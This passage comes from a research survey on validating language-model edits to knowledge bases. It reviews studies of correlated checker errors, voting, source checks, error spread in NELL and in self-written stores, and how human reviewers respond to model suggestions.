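| Several models, by vote | What each of them learned | Errors that most of them share |
| A model that reads the cited source | The source's text, if the proposer wrote from memory | Errors in the source |
| A model that searches for other sources | Text the proposer may never have seen | Errors that many sources repeat |

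### Asking the same model again

In Evo-DKD, the model that wrote an edit can also be the one that answers the yes-or-no question about it, but it will probably approve anything it learned wrongly in training. Asking again can still catch slips, such as a dropped word, and claims on which the model's answer changes with the wording. Most of the wrong triples that Evontree's first filter caught were found this way.

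A model's answers can also contradict each other, which proves that at least one is wrong. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, had 12 models compare pairs of dates, places and relatives. On one set of 20 items from ancient history, 9.5% of DeepSeek-R1's comparisons conflicted with the overall order that its answers implied, as did 14.7% of those by OpenAI's o4-mini. But a model with no contradictions could still be wrong about everything, as in the paper's example of a coherent world where every country lies at the North Pole.

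Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, look for contradictions by asking a model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The system counts the statement as true if the model can only verify it, and as false if the model can only refute it. If the model reports that it can do both or neither, the system gives no verdict.

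The test used 800 question-and-answer pairs, half of them correct. For the three larger models, including GPT-4o, the new method's average F1 was 0.70 on hard science questions and 0.74 on short factual ones, up from 0.63 and 0.66 with a single true-or-false question. But the method used about twice as many tokens and reached a verdict on fewer than 60% of the pairs. In about 30% of cases, the models both verified and refuted the same answer. The comparison also favors the new method, because the single question was scored on every pair, including the hard ones that the new method skipped. In a knowledge base, a person would have to deal with the more than 40% left undecided.

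Allen and colleagues also built a medical knowledge base of 28 rules and 200 facts. They deliberately included some false rules, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. Software applied the rules and derived 712 more statements, including that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o tried both to verify and to refute each derived statement.

The rules' conclusions conflicted with GPT-4o's answers in 92 cases. In 25 of them the rules implied that an opioid was not addictive, and in 11 that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is reasonable because low doses protect some patients and cause bleeding in others.

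This approach could help with schema edits. A reasoner cannot detect a false rule that contradicts nothing in the store, but a model can sometimes flag the rule's consequences as obviously wrong. The 25 opioid conflicts also share a pattern, so a curator could trace them to the rule that caused them.

The 92 conflicts don't show what share of the false conclusions GPT-4o caught, because the results don't include how many it missed. The planted errors could also be corrected with any medical textbook. People had written the false rules, so GPT-4o's knowledge was independent of them. If GPT-4o had proposed the rule about benzodiazepines because it had learned something false, it would have been much less likely to refute the conclusion about Valium.

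### How often two models miss the same error

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 proposed edits are wrong. Two models check each edit, each misses 20% of the wrong ones, and the software accepts only the edits that both approve. If the misses are independent, 4% of the wrong edits (0.2 × 0.2), or eight, get past both models. If the two models miss exactly the same edits, 40 get through, the same number as with one model.

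Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the models miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong edits, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

| Correlation between misses | Share of wrong edits both miss | Wrong edits accepted, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
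| 0 (independent) | 4% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 40 |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, a second checker in this example would reduce the accepted errors from 40 to 16. That reduction is well worth having, but a checker with independent errors would leave only 8. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that the overlap may be larger when one model judges text that another wrote, as happens with proposed edits.

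Choosing a checker from a different model family may do little to keep it from accepting the same false claims as the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

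The formula helps explain why. If the two checkers in the example each missed 10% of wrong edits instead of 20%, with the correlation still at 0.25, about 3.3% of wrong edits would get past both. If each still missed 20% but the correlation were zero, 4% would get past both. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore prioritize accuracy over a different manufacturer.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and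 colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second strong model would therefore share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain. This doesn't make better models worse checkers, because they make fewer mistakes overall.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. This resembles a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models prefer their own writing, but a preference for familiar prose can't explain it, because the answers were multiple choice. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, which would happen often when a model checks its own edits.

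The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. This is a problem for designs that save money by having a small model check a large one, since the small model may reject facts that only the large model got right.

Curators can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues present models with pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test reveals those six errors but misses the other four, because accepting only the false claim looks the same as accepting only the true one.

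### Letting several models vote

Some knowledge bases already require models to agree on a fact before adding it. *ChronoMedKG* (2026), a medical knowledge graph, by default keeps a triple only if at least two different language models agree on it. For 87% of the triples it kept, every model that processed the source document agreed. Requiring agreement rules out a misreading by a single model, but several models may misread an ambiguous document in the same way.

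A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. But when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so models that shared a mistake could easily outvote those that were correct.

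*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) describes the closest test to checking edits. It used 13,530 facts from three datasets, which people or earlier researchers had already labeled true or false. Four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters voted on each fact. Three matching votes decided the result, and a larger or commercial model broke ties. Voting didn't consistently beat the individual models. Current leading models would do much better on everyday facts, but the result is still relevant to anyone hoping to get reliable checks by combining several small models.

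Accuracy is a misleading score for a checker when a knowledge base contains few errors. In one of the datasets, a sample from the knowledge base YAGO, about 99% of the 1,386 facts are true, so a program that approved everything would be about 99% accurate but miss all of the roughly 14 errors. A checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate are far more informative in such cases.

When models tend to make the same errors, each one added to a vote helps less than the last. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli, who found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Requiring all of them to approve an edit would catch more errors than a majority vote, but would also raise more false alarms. If two checkers each flag 5% of the 800 correct edits in the example, together they flag between 40 and 80, depending on how many of the same edits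 they flag.

Disagreement may be more useful for deciding what people should read, as in the workflows that Tsaneva and colleagues tested. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, by Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, uses models' combined verdicts to guide the sampling of facts when estimating a knowledge graph's accuracy. In this kind of stratified sampling, people check a random sample from each group of facts. Bad verdicts make the grouping less helpful but don't bias the estimate, because the labels come from people.

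### Comparing an edit with its sources

A document can supply evidence that questioning the proposer would not. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) describes an early checker that can judge a triple using the model's memory, documents the user supplies, an existing knowledge base such as Wikidata, or a web search. It can also answer that there isn't enough information.

If a search of Wikidata finds nothing, the program issues a warning and the model judges the triple from memory, which could easily undo the benefit of the design. A model's memory is least reliable on new and obscure subjects, which are also the most likely to be missing from Wikidata. Software that logs only the final verdict would record an approval from memory as if Wikidata had supported it.

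CLARA, the program that the Cell Ontology team is developing, finds the papers associated with a term, splits the term's definition into individual assertions, and checks whether the papers support or contradict each one. It can also check the formal part of a definition. Splitting matters because a definition can be mostly right. For example, the sample definition in the editors' standard prompt describes a tuft cell in the duct of the pancreas and states, among other things, that the cell is present in humans and rats, is normally absent in mice, and produces prostaglandin D2. A paper could support two of these claims and contradict the third, and a single verdict on the whole definition might not show the contradiction.

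Tan and colleagues report that CLARA achieved precision and recall above 0.9 in a pilot with 689 assertions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what share of unsupported assertions CLARA catches, because the scores could instead describe how well it recognizes supported ones. If 95% of the assertions had support, a program that always answered "supported" would score 0.95 on precision and 1.0 on recall for supported assertions while catching no unsupported ones. Tan and colleagues plan a larger evaluation.

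The available sources often neither support nor contradict a claim. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A language model then compared some of their claims with Wikipedia and selected websites. The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so an article's wording couldn't bias it toward sources that agreed with the article. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient to settle the other 30.5%.

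Those unsettled claims are a problem for any automatic rule. Discarding only refuted claims would remove about one claim in 80 and keep every claim the sources didn't cover. Keeping only supported claims would be safer but would discard many true ones. On the page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and refuted none. When the checker also used the selected websites, it found support for five of the remaining six.

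As a model writes about less familiar subjects, sources neither support nor refute a growing share of its claims. GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia grew from one starting article by following links. The sources supported 94% of claims one link away and 56% six links away, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or less. A knowledge base that grows this way would gradually accumulate claims that its source check can't judge, and the low refuted share could make it look more accurate than it is.

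### When a source supports a false claim

A citation check tests whether a source states a claim, not whether the claim is true. Physicists once reported a form of the nucleus niobium-86 with a half-life of about 56 seconds, but later work showed that this form doesn't exist. If a model added the original claim to a knowledge base and cited the report, the edit would pass even a perfect citation check.

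*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 claims from expert-curated databases, labeled by whether the curators now accept them. One false claim, "CSK directly activates SRC", would probably pass a consistency test because CSK and SRC are both proteins.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each of the 406 claims from two of the databases against one abstract that an expert had chosen as a reference. Its verdicts matched the curators' labels for only 60.3% of the claims. With five abstracts from an automatic search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. The table compares several ways of checking these claims with the same model. The wrong verdicts are those left after subtracting the matching and undecided ones.

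| Evidence available to Sonnet 4.6 | SIGNOR: right | Undecided | Wrong | ConnectomeDB: right | Undecided | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | 63% | 26% | 11% | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| Five retrieved abstracts | 66% | 10% | 24% | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| Repeated searches | 78% | 10% | 12% | 70% | 8% | 22% |
| Repeated searches with a stored record of evidence (ProClaim) | 80% | 12% | 8% | 78% | 5% | 17% |

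After a quick search, the model gave definite verdicts more often, but roughly twice as many were wrong. Ai and colleagues found that when a few abstracts didn't support a claim, the model tended to treat the claim as refuted, so it would reject many correct facts if used to check edits. Shami and colleagues found that retrieval improved results inconsistently, and that fetching the web pages took nearly six minutes per fact, although software can process many facts at once.

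More thorough searching worked much better. ProClaim, built by Ai and colleagues, records relevant facts from each paper and whether they support or refute the claim, and uses that record to choose what to look for next. A separate judge determines when the evidence is sufficient, with a limit of four rounds. The system still contradicted the curators on about one in six of the ConnectomeDB claims.

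Claims from the other three databases were harder to judge from memory, partly because Ai and colleagues had removed those a model could judge without searching. On claims about nuclear physics, including the one about niobium-86, ProClaim was right 52% of the time, compared with 13% for Sonnet given five abstracts.

Ai and colleagues also tested PaperQA2, the program CLARA uses to read papers. PaperQA2's verdicts matched the curators' on 71% of the SIGNOR claims and 70% of the ConnectomeDB claims. These scores aren't directly comparable with CLARA's because the measures and claims differ. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since checking whether a field accepts a claim can require reading the papers that disagree with it, whereas checking whether a particular paper supports the claim requires reading that paper.

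An edit can also pass a citation check while leaving out something important. Every assertion in a definition may have support even if the definition omits its most important exception. To catch an omission like the one in the Ozempic triple, a checker would have to test whether the triple is a broader claim than the user's sentence, as well as whether the two agree.

The source must also be independent of the knowledge base. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, so finding a DBpedia fact on Wikipedia shows only that the fact was copied correctly. Shami and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from the search results when they checked such facts. A model that searches its own wiki for evidence has the same problem, because a page it wrote last month can appear to confirm the edit it is proposing today.

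## Whether accepted errors lead to more errors

When a model uses a page it wrote to support a new edit, an error on that page can lead to another error. If this happens often, a wrong edit that passes the checks does more harm than the one false statement it adds. Suppose each accepted error leads, on average, to b more accepted errors. If b is below 1, one error eventually becomes 1/(1 − b) errors, counting the original. That is two errors if b is 0.5 and ten if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, errors keep spreading until something stops them.

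A larger b also makes review worthwhile for more edits. In the earlier example, a $5 review paid for itself if a wrong edit would do at least $66 of damage. If b is 0.5 and each later error does as much damage as the first, the break-even point falls to $33. The experiments on this question don't measure b directly, but they show several ways that errors spread and a few ways to limit that spread.

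### How NELL came to list persistent cookies as baked goods

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first long run of NELL. The program collected facts from web pages for 67 days and used the facts it had accepted to learn how to find more. Its methods were much simpler than those of today's language models, but like a language model that edits its own knowledge base, it read from the same store it wrote to.

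NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components proposed new facts. One learned phrases that often surround known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and looked for other names in the same phrases. Another searched for web lists and tables that contained known examples and extracted the other entries. A third classified names by their wording, treating a name ending in "peak" as probably a mountain. The last learned rules for inferring one relation from another, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

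A separate program decided which proposals to accept. It accepted any fact that a single component rated above 90% likely, and less certain facts if more than one component had proposed them. For facts found through phrases, the rating was 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of phrases that had produced the fact. Three phrases gave 87.5% and four gave about 94%, so four were enough for acceptance. The formula treats each phrase as having an independent 50% chance of being wrong, but phrases that NELL learned from the same mistake are likely to be wrong together.

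The program also checked for consistency, rejecting any fact that would put something in two mutually exclusive categories and any relation between the wrong kinds of things. Accepted facts were permanent because this version of NELL had no step for removing them.

| Iterations | Facts accepted | Estimated precision | Wrong (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
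| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

People judged a random sample of 100 facts from each period. The accuracy estimates could be off by up to about ten points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be due to chance. By the end, about a quarter of the 242,453 facts were wrong.

Carlson and colleagues give an example of how errors spread in NELL. NELL listed "cookies" as a baked good. Web pages often mention that cookies "are enabled in" a browser, so NELL learned "X are enabled in" as a phrase that indicates baked goods and used it to propose "persistent cookies" as another. The component that classified names by their wording also classified this one as a baked good, because it ended in "cookies", and NELL added it to its knowledge base. The original fact about cookies was true, so even a perfect check on individual facts would not have stopped NELL from learning the bad phrase.

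It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from mistakes like this. NELL found the easiest facts first, so its precision would have fallen somewhat even if b had been zero. Carlson and colleagues think both causes contributed. Separating them would require a second run in which people removed errors as they appeared.

The decline also varied widely between categories. In samples of 25, every record label NELL had accepted was correct in all three periods, while precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero. Much of what it accepted as card games was casino spam, such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". If all 2,472 card games it accepted in the last period were wrong, that one category out of 123 supplied about 8% of the period's errors. A person who read ten recent facts from each category would have quickly noticed the problem with card games.

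People reviewed the inference rules in only a few minutes and approved 92% of them. They rejected one that would have placed certain media companies in New York. But fewer than 1% of the accepted facts rested on these rules alone. The learned phrases contributed to far more of them, and nobody reviewed those phrases, although "X are enabled in" is effectively a rule for finding baked goods. Carlson and colleagues suggest that NELL could ask a person about a doubtful phrase, which would take seconds to answer. For a modern system, this is a reason to have a person review anything that generates further edits, such as an extraction prompt or a template, as well as formal schema edits.

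*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of NELL with about 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence score and a record of its source. The system's daily work included removing old incorrect beliefs, and people could interact with it through a public website. Accepted errors were therefore no longer permanent, although many remained in the store.

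### Ten records about an invented company

NELL's errors came partly from the web. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, removed that source by testing a language model that read only its own store. They invented companies and gave each one a figure, such as 68.91 million for Baldrix Holdings. A store began with ten records of the figure, some with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, software picked eight records at random, the model read them and answered a question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store as a new record. The store was append-only, so no record was ever removed.

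In the largest experiment, nine of the ten starting records were false. Five small open models each ran through 44 companies, for 220 runs in total. In 173 runs, more than half of the final records were false, and usually almost all were. In 39 runs, the final false share was below about 31%, and the other eight runs ended in between. The average false share of 79% therefore describes a typical run poorly.

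The outcome can be settled early, as two runs of Google's Gemma 3 27B show. In both runs, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run it still gave the true figure, and after 150 steps 7% of the records were false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and 99.4% of the records were false at the end. The two runs used different companies and numbers, which may explain the different answers. Across the 220 runs, the choice of company and false figure accounted for about 58% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model accounted for 6%.

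Larger models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, although Chen and colleagues had predicted a rate below half. Both models are old by now, and the result is less damning than it looks, because a person who knew nothing about Baldrix Holdings would probably also believe nine records out of ten if they agreed.

Stores that began mostly true are a better test of whether errors multiply. When Gemma started with one false record in ten, its store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. Gemma would have prevented this by following the majority of its records. So a single accepted error can spread to most of the records on a topic, at least when the model has no knowledge of its own to check it against.

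Errors are much less likely to spread when a model has already learned the correct facts. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small models and the capitals of 36 real places, using another real capital as the false answer. Their figures imply that about 5% of runs ended with mostly false records when one record in ten was false at the start, and about 17% did when nine in ten were. When every record the models read was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best. But people often build a knowledge base to hold facts that a model hasn't learned, such as a company's internal records, and the results for invented companies are probably a better guide to those cases.

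### Predicting which way a store will drift

Chen and colleagues used a simple rule to predict whether the share of false records would rise or fall. Suppose one of the eight records that the model reads is false. If the model repeats the falsehood more than one time in eight, more than an eighth of the records it adds are false, and the share rises. If it repeats the falsehood less often, the share falls. The rule predicted the direction correctly in 353 of the 360 real-fact runs.

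The rule's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. These runs began with one false record in ten, and the false share fell in most of them, so always predicting a fall would have been right about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the model copied falsehoods in the same runs whose outcomes they used that rate to predict. The rule is still useful because curators could measure the copying rate before turning a system on, by giving the model sets of eight records with one wrong and counting how often it repeats the error.

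The rule depends on how the software chooses records. Most real systems search for the records closest in meaning to the question instead of picking at random. In a small test with this kind of search, stores that began with one false record in ten ended mostly false 3% of the time, compared with 53% under random selection. Stores that began with nine false records in ten ended mostly false 100% of the time, compared with 93% under random selection.

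The search had this effect because it kept returning the same eight records, so the model received nearly the same evidence at every step. The search didn't select records for being true. A question about a company's revenue doesn't contain the figure, so a search based on it has almost no way to tell a correct figure from one with a wrong digit. Similarity search would probably help an accurate store stay that way, but it would also make a store with many errors harder to repair.

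### Why early verification works better

In an append-only store, adding true records is the only way to reduce the share of false ones. Suppose a store starts with N records, F of them false. The model then adds W records of its own, and people or reliable sources add R verified ones. In the worst case, everything the model adds is false, so

highest possible false share = (F + W) / (N + W + R).

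If nine of the first ten records are false and the model adds 150 more, at most 159 of the 160 records (99.4%) can be false. Many of the runs ended at or near this limit. Adding 40 verified records lowers the limit to 159 of 200 (79.5%). To guarantee that true records outnumber false ones, people would have to verify and add 159 records, more than the model wrote.

Verification can do much more than this worst case suggests, because it also changes what the model reads before it answers. Adding fifteen true records to the original ten would by itself cut the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding them after the model had written another 150 false records would cut it only from 99.4% to 90.9%.

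Chen and colleagues tested this by adding the same number of verified records at different times. The table shows how often the store ended up with mostly false records in 15 runs of each schedule.

| When verified records arrived | 15 verified records | 45 verified records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20% | 7% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 20% |
| At the end | 40% | 47% |
| Never | 47% | 47% |

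These percentages are rough because the runs covered only three companies. With 44 companies, 79% of the stores without verification ended mostly false, compared with 47% for the three. But early verification also did best in a follow-up with 1,980 runs. With 45 verified records, the average false share was 59% of its highest possible value when the verified records came first, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came last.

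This suggests that expert approval could take less time. A curator could check the first few edits on each new topic closely, then rely more on automated validation once the knowledge base has several verified statements about that topic. An organization that let the model write freely and corrected its errors at the end of the year would get much less from the same number of review hours.

### When an agreement gate protects the error

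An agreement gate is meant to keep errors out by storing a new record only if it agrees with the model's existing answers or the records already stored. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version that accepted an answer only if it matched the majority of the eight records the model had just read.

When the store began mostly true, the gate helped or did no harm for all five models. When it began mostly false, the gate drove every model's store to about 99.3% false. In a repeat with three of the models and no gate, the stores ended 73% to 93% false on average.

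The result follows from arithmetic. If nine of ten records are false, any eight of them include at least seven false ones, so the gate rejects every true answer. Only false records can then enter, and the false majority keeps growing. If nine of ten are true, the gate rejects every false answer for the same reason. The starting majority determines which answer can enter, regardless of how well the model reads the evidence.

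An agreement gate can keep errors in place even in a store where 95% of the statements are true, because it compares a new record with others on the same topic, and a new topic may have only one. If that record is wrong, the gate will reject every later correction. A strict agreement gate could, for example, have rejected a more accurate version of the Ozempic triple because it disagreed with the one already there.

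Other researchers have had better results with gates. Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate, cited by Chen and colleagues, reduced contamination by checking whether a model gives consistent answers when asked repeatedly. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since Chen and colleagues' own gate did well when most of the store was true at the start, and they describe it as weaker than any gate in actual use. One system they cite combines several considerations, including how recent and how novel the information is, and another keeps different types of records separate.

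A gate would be safer if it compared an edit with something the model hadn't written. ChronoMedKG comes closer to this by requiring two models to extract the same fact from a document. When a new edit contradicts an old record, the software could also send both to a person instead of automatically keeping the old one.

### What a label can add

Labeling each record with its source might also help, because the model could give less weight to its own earlier answers. Chen and colleagues expected labeling to reduce errors in stores that began with mostly false records, but it did so for only two of five models. In one case, it reduced the rate at which a model repeated falsehoods from 80% to 22%, and in another it raised the rate from 31% to 58%.

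In an experiment with three kinds of label, all five models did best when the labels correctly showed which records were true, worse when the labels were scrambled, and worst when they were misleading. But when Chen and colleagues added partly reliable labels, every model did worse with scrambled labels than with mildly misleading ones, which is hard to explain.

A label such as "AI agent", which the Experimental Factor Ontology uses, shouldn't count as protection by itself. It shows who wrote an entry, which helps a model judge the entry only if AI-written entries are wrong more often than others. A label such as "a curator compared this with the source" would be more useful.

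An append-only store keeps its true records even when most of its records are false. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and had four models answer each question eight times, each time with a new random selection of records. The models were right 13% to 23% of the time on a single try, but for 63% to 75% of the questions, at least one of the eight answers was right. An auditor who reads the whole store can still find the true record, but may not be able to if the model can rewrite the store.

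### Notes that a model keeps rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied stores of this second type in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Their agents turned experience from past tasks into written lessons and kept revising them. Such a store holds more advice about how to do things than facts about the world, but the model both writes it and reads from it.

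One test used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the repeated updates caused the decline.

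The fall from 100% to 53% exaggerates the damage, because Zhang and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve. They later used 33 puzzles and repeated the experiment ten times. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of these without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, which is still a large decline for a model that has seen the answers.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted how the model could update its notes. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates.

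| How the model could update its notes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, with no rewriting | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and that also hiding the old notes raised it by another 20. This suggests that the old notes did more harm than rewriting, which they call the most damaging single step. It is some of the best evidence that accepted errors lead to more errors, since the model wrote worse notes when it could see its earlier ones. Mistakes in the old notes may not be the whole reason, because the model might also have written less about a new puzzle when an old note seemed to cover it already.

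If a model can't see the existing pages when it updates a knowledge base, it will fill the knowledge base with duplicates. One compromise would be to have the model draft each statement from the source alone, then compare the draft with the existing pages. The experiment also supports letting a model delete notes, which raised accuracy from 50% to 64% when the old notes were visible. Knowledge base software could hide a deleted statement from the model and keep a copy for auditors.

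Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own notes, so they could inspect, revise and delete entries.

| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models did better with notes at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still had a net gain at the end, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have done better without notes. The before-and-after test that Chong and colleagues used could detect such a decline, but it requires questions with known answers, which many knowledge bases don't have.

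Sometimes a single note does noticeable harm. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure made the agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing the procedure raised the agent's success rate.

### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this problem error reproduction. Suppose an agent in the simulated shop stores a rule to always check the next page of results before buying. It follows the rule on 20 tasks, and the software records what it did. A curator then deletes the rule. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it finds 20 tasks where it checked the next page first, and it may write the same rule again.

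The equivalent in a knowledge base would be a false statement that the model has already used in summaries, classifications and other pages. Correcting the original statement leaves the errors in those places, and the model may later restore the false statement because so many pages seem to support it. Correcting the knowledge base properly requires knowing which later edits depended on the false statement, as with the company whose amended filing changed a stored profit margin.

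Wang and colleagues' solution, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past tasks and their outcomes but no general lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves relevant records, writes guidance if it seems useful, and discards it afterward. Wang and colleagues compared this with other designs using three language models and three sets of tasks. The table shows each design's average success rate across the nine combinations of model and task set.

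| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better than none on average, so *More Memory, Worse Agents* slightly overstates the result in its title. The clearest evidence against stored lessons is that adding them to the records lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%. Anti-Persistence did best, but this could be partly because its guidance was specific to the task, not only because old errors had less chance to persist.

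Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier lessons and later ones, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction, but the experiment doesn't establish how often errors return in this way. They also acknowledge that their own design still allows errors to return by one route, because bad temporary guidance can affect the record of a task and the agent can later learn from that record.

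Their approach suits a knowledge base whose original documents are available and quick to search. The model could then write a summary when someone needs it instead of storing one permanently. The approach is less suitable for a shared catalog such as the Cell Ontology, because databases need its definitions to stay the same.

### Following a note back to its source

A system can also keep its lessons and make them easier to check. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of the task it came from and to the full record of that task. The agent reads the lessons first, with instructions to open the linked record if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a task that failed.

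For example, an agent using another memory system had a rule that a task involving a lamp was complete once the object was next to the lit lamp. The record the rule was based on contradicted it, but the agent couldn't see that record. The agent followed the rule and failed a task that it could solve without any memory.

Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no links. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 90.2 with the links, 87.0 without them and 79.5 with no memory. They also measured how often an agent failed a task that it normally solved without memory. The links reduced this from 6.5% to 4.5%.

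That reduction is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had normally solved. More direct evidence comes from a language model's review of the failures on tasks the agent had solved every time without memory. The model attributed 26 of these failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had no links, and 13 when it had them.

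Links are more useful than the source labels that Chen and colleagues tested, because the model can check the claim itself instead of guessing from its origin. In the Ozempic example, a model that followed a link to the user's sentence could have seen that the recommendation was invented, but it would still have needed a reason to look. WikiTrace's agents opened the records in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. A false statement that seems complete and contradicts nothing may not prompt a check.

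Lee and colleagues built the store once from past tasks, and the agents using it couldn't change it. Their experiment therefore shows that links help a model avoid errors already in a store, but it didn't test whether links would keep those errors from spreading as the model adds to the store. The links would help less if an earlier error had influenced the linked record.

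## How well human reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Expert approval and selective review both depend on reviewers usually noticing when an edit is wrong. The Cell Ontology relies on this for every change. In experiments, people's success has depended heavily on what they could see next to the item they were checking, and seeing the model's own opinion often made them worse at finding its errors.

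### Nineteen engineers with a model's suggestions

The closest test comes from the group that later built OntoExtend. In *Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025) asked 19 ontology engineers to judge whether an ontology could answer a competency question. Each engineer had up to 20 questions, ten of them with a suggestion from OpenAI's o1-preview, which gave a yes or no and a formal query to support it. The engineers always had the ontology open in Protégé, so they could check the suggestion themselves.

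| Engineers' accuracy | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 72% | 76% |
| Questions the model got right | 70% | 83% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 72% | 44% |

The overall gain of four points wasn't statistically significant. On its own, o1-preview scored 75% on the same questions and the smaller o3-mini scored 72%, so the engineers and the model together did about as well as either did separately.

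The last row matters most for reviewing edits. Without suggestions, the engineers did as well on the questions the model got wrong as on the others, so those questions weren't unusually hard for people. When they were shown the model's wrong suggestions, they did worse than chance. The model was wrong on only about six of the 20 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

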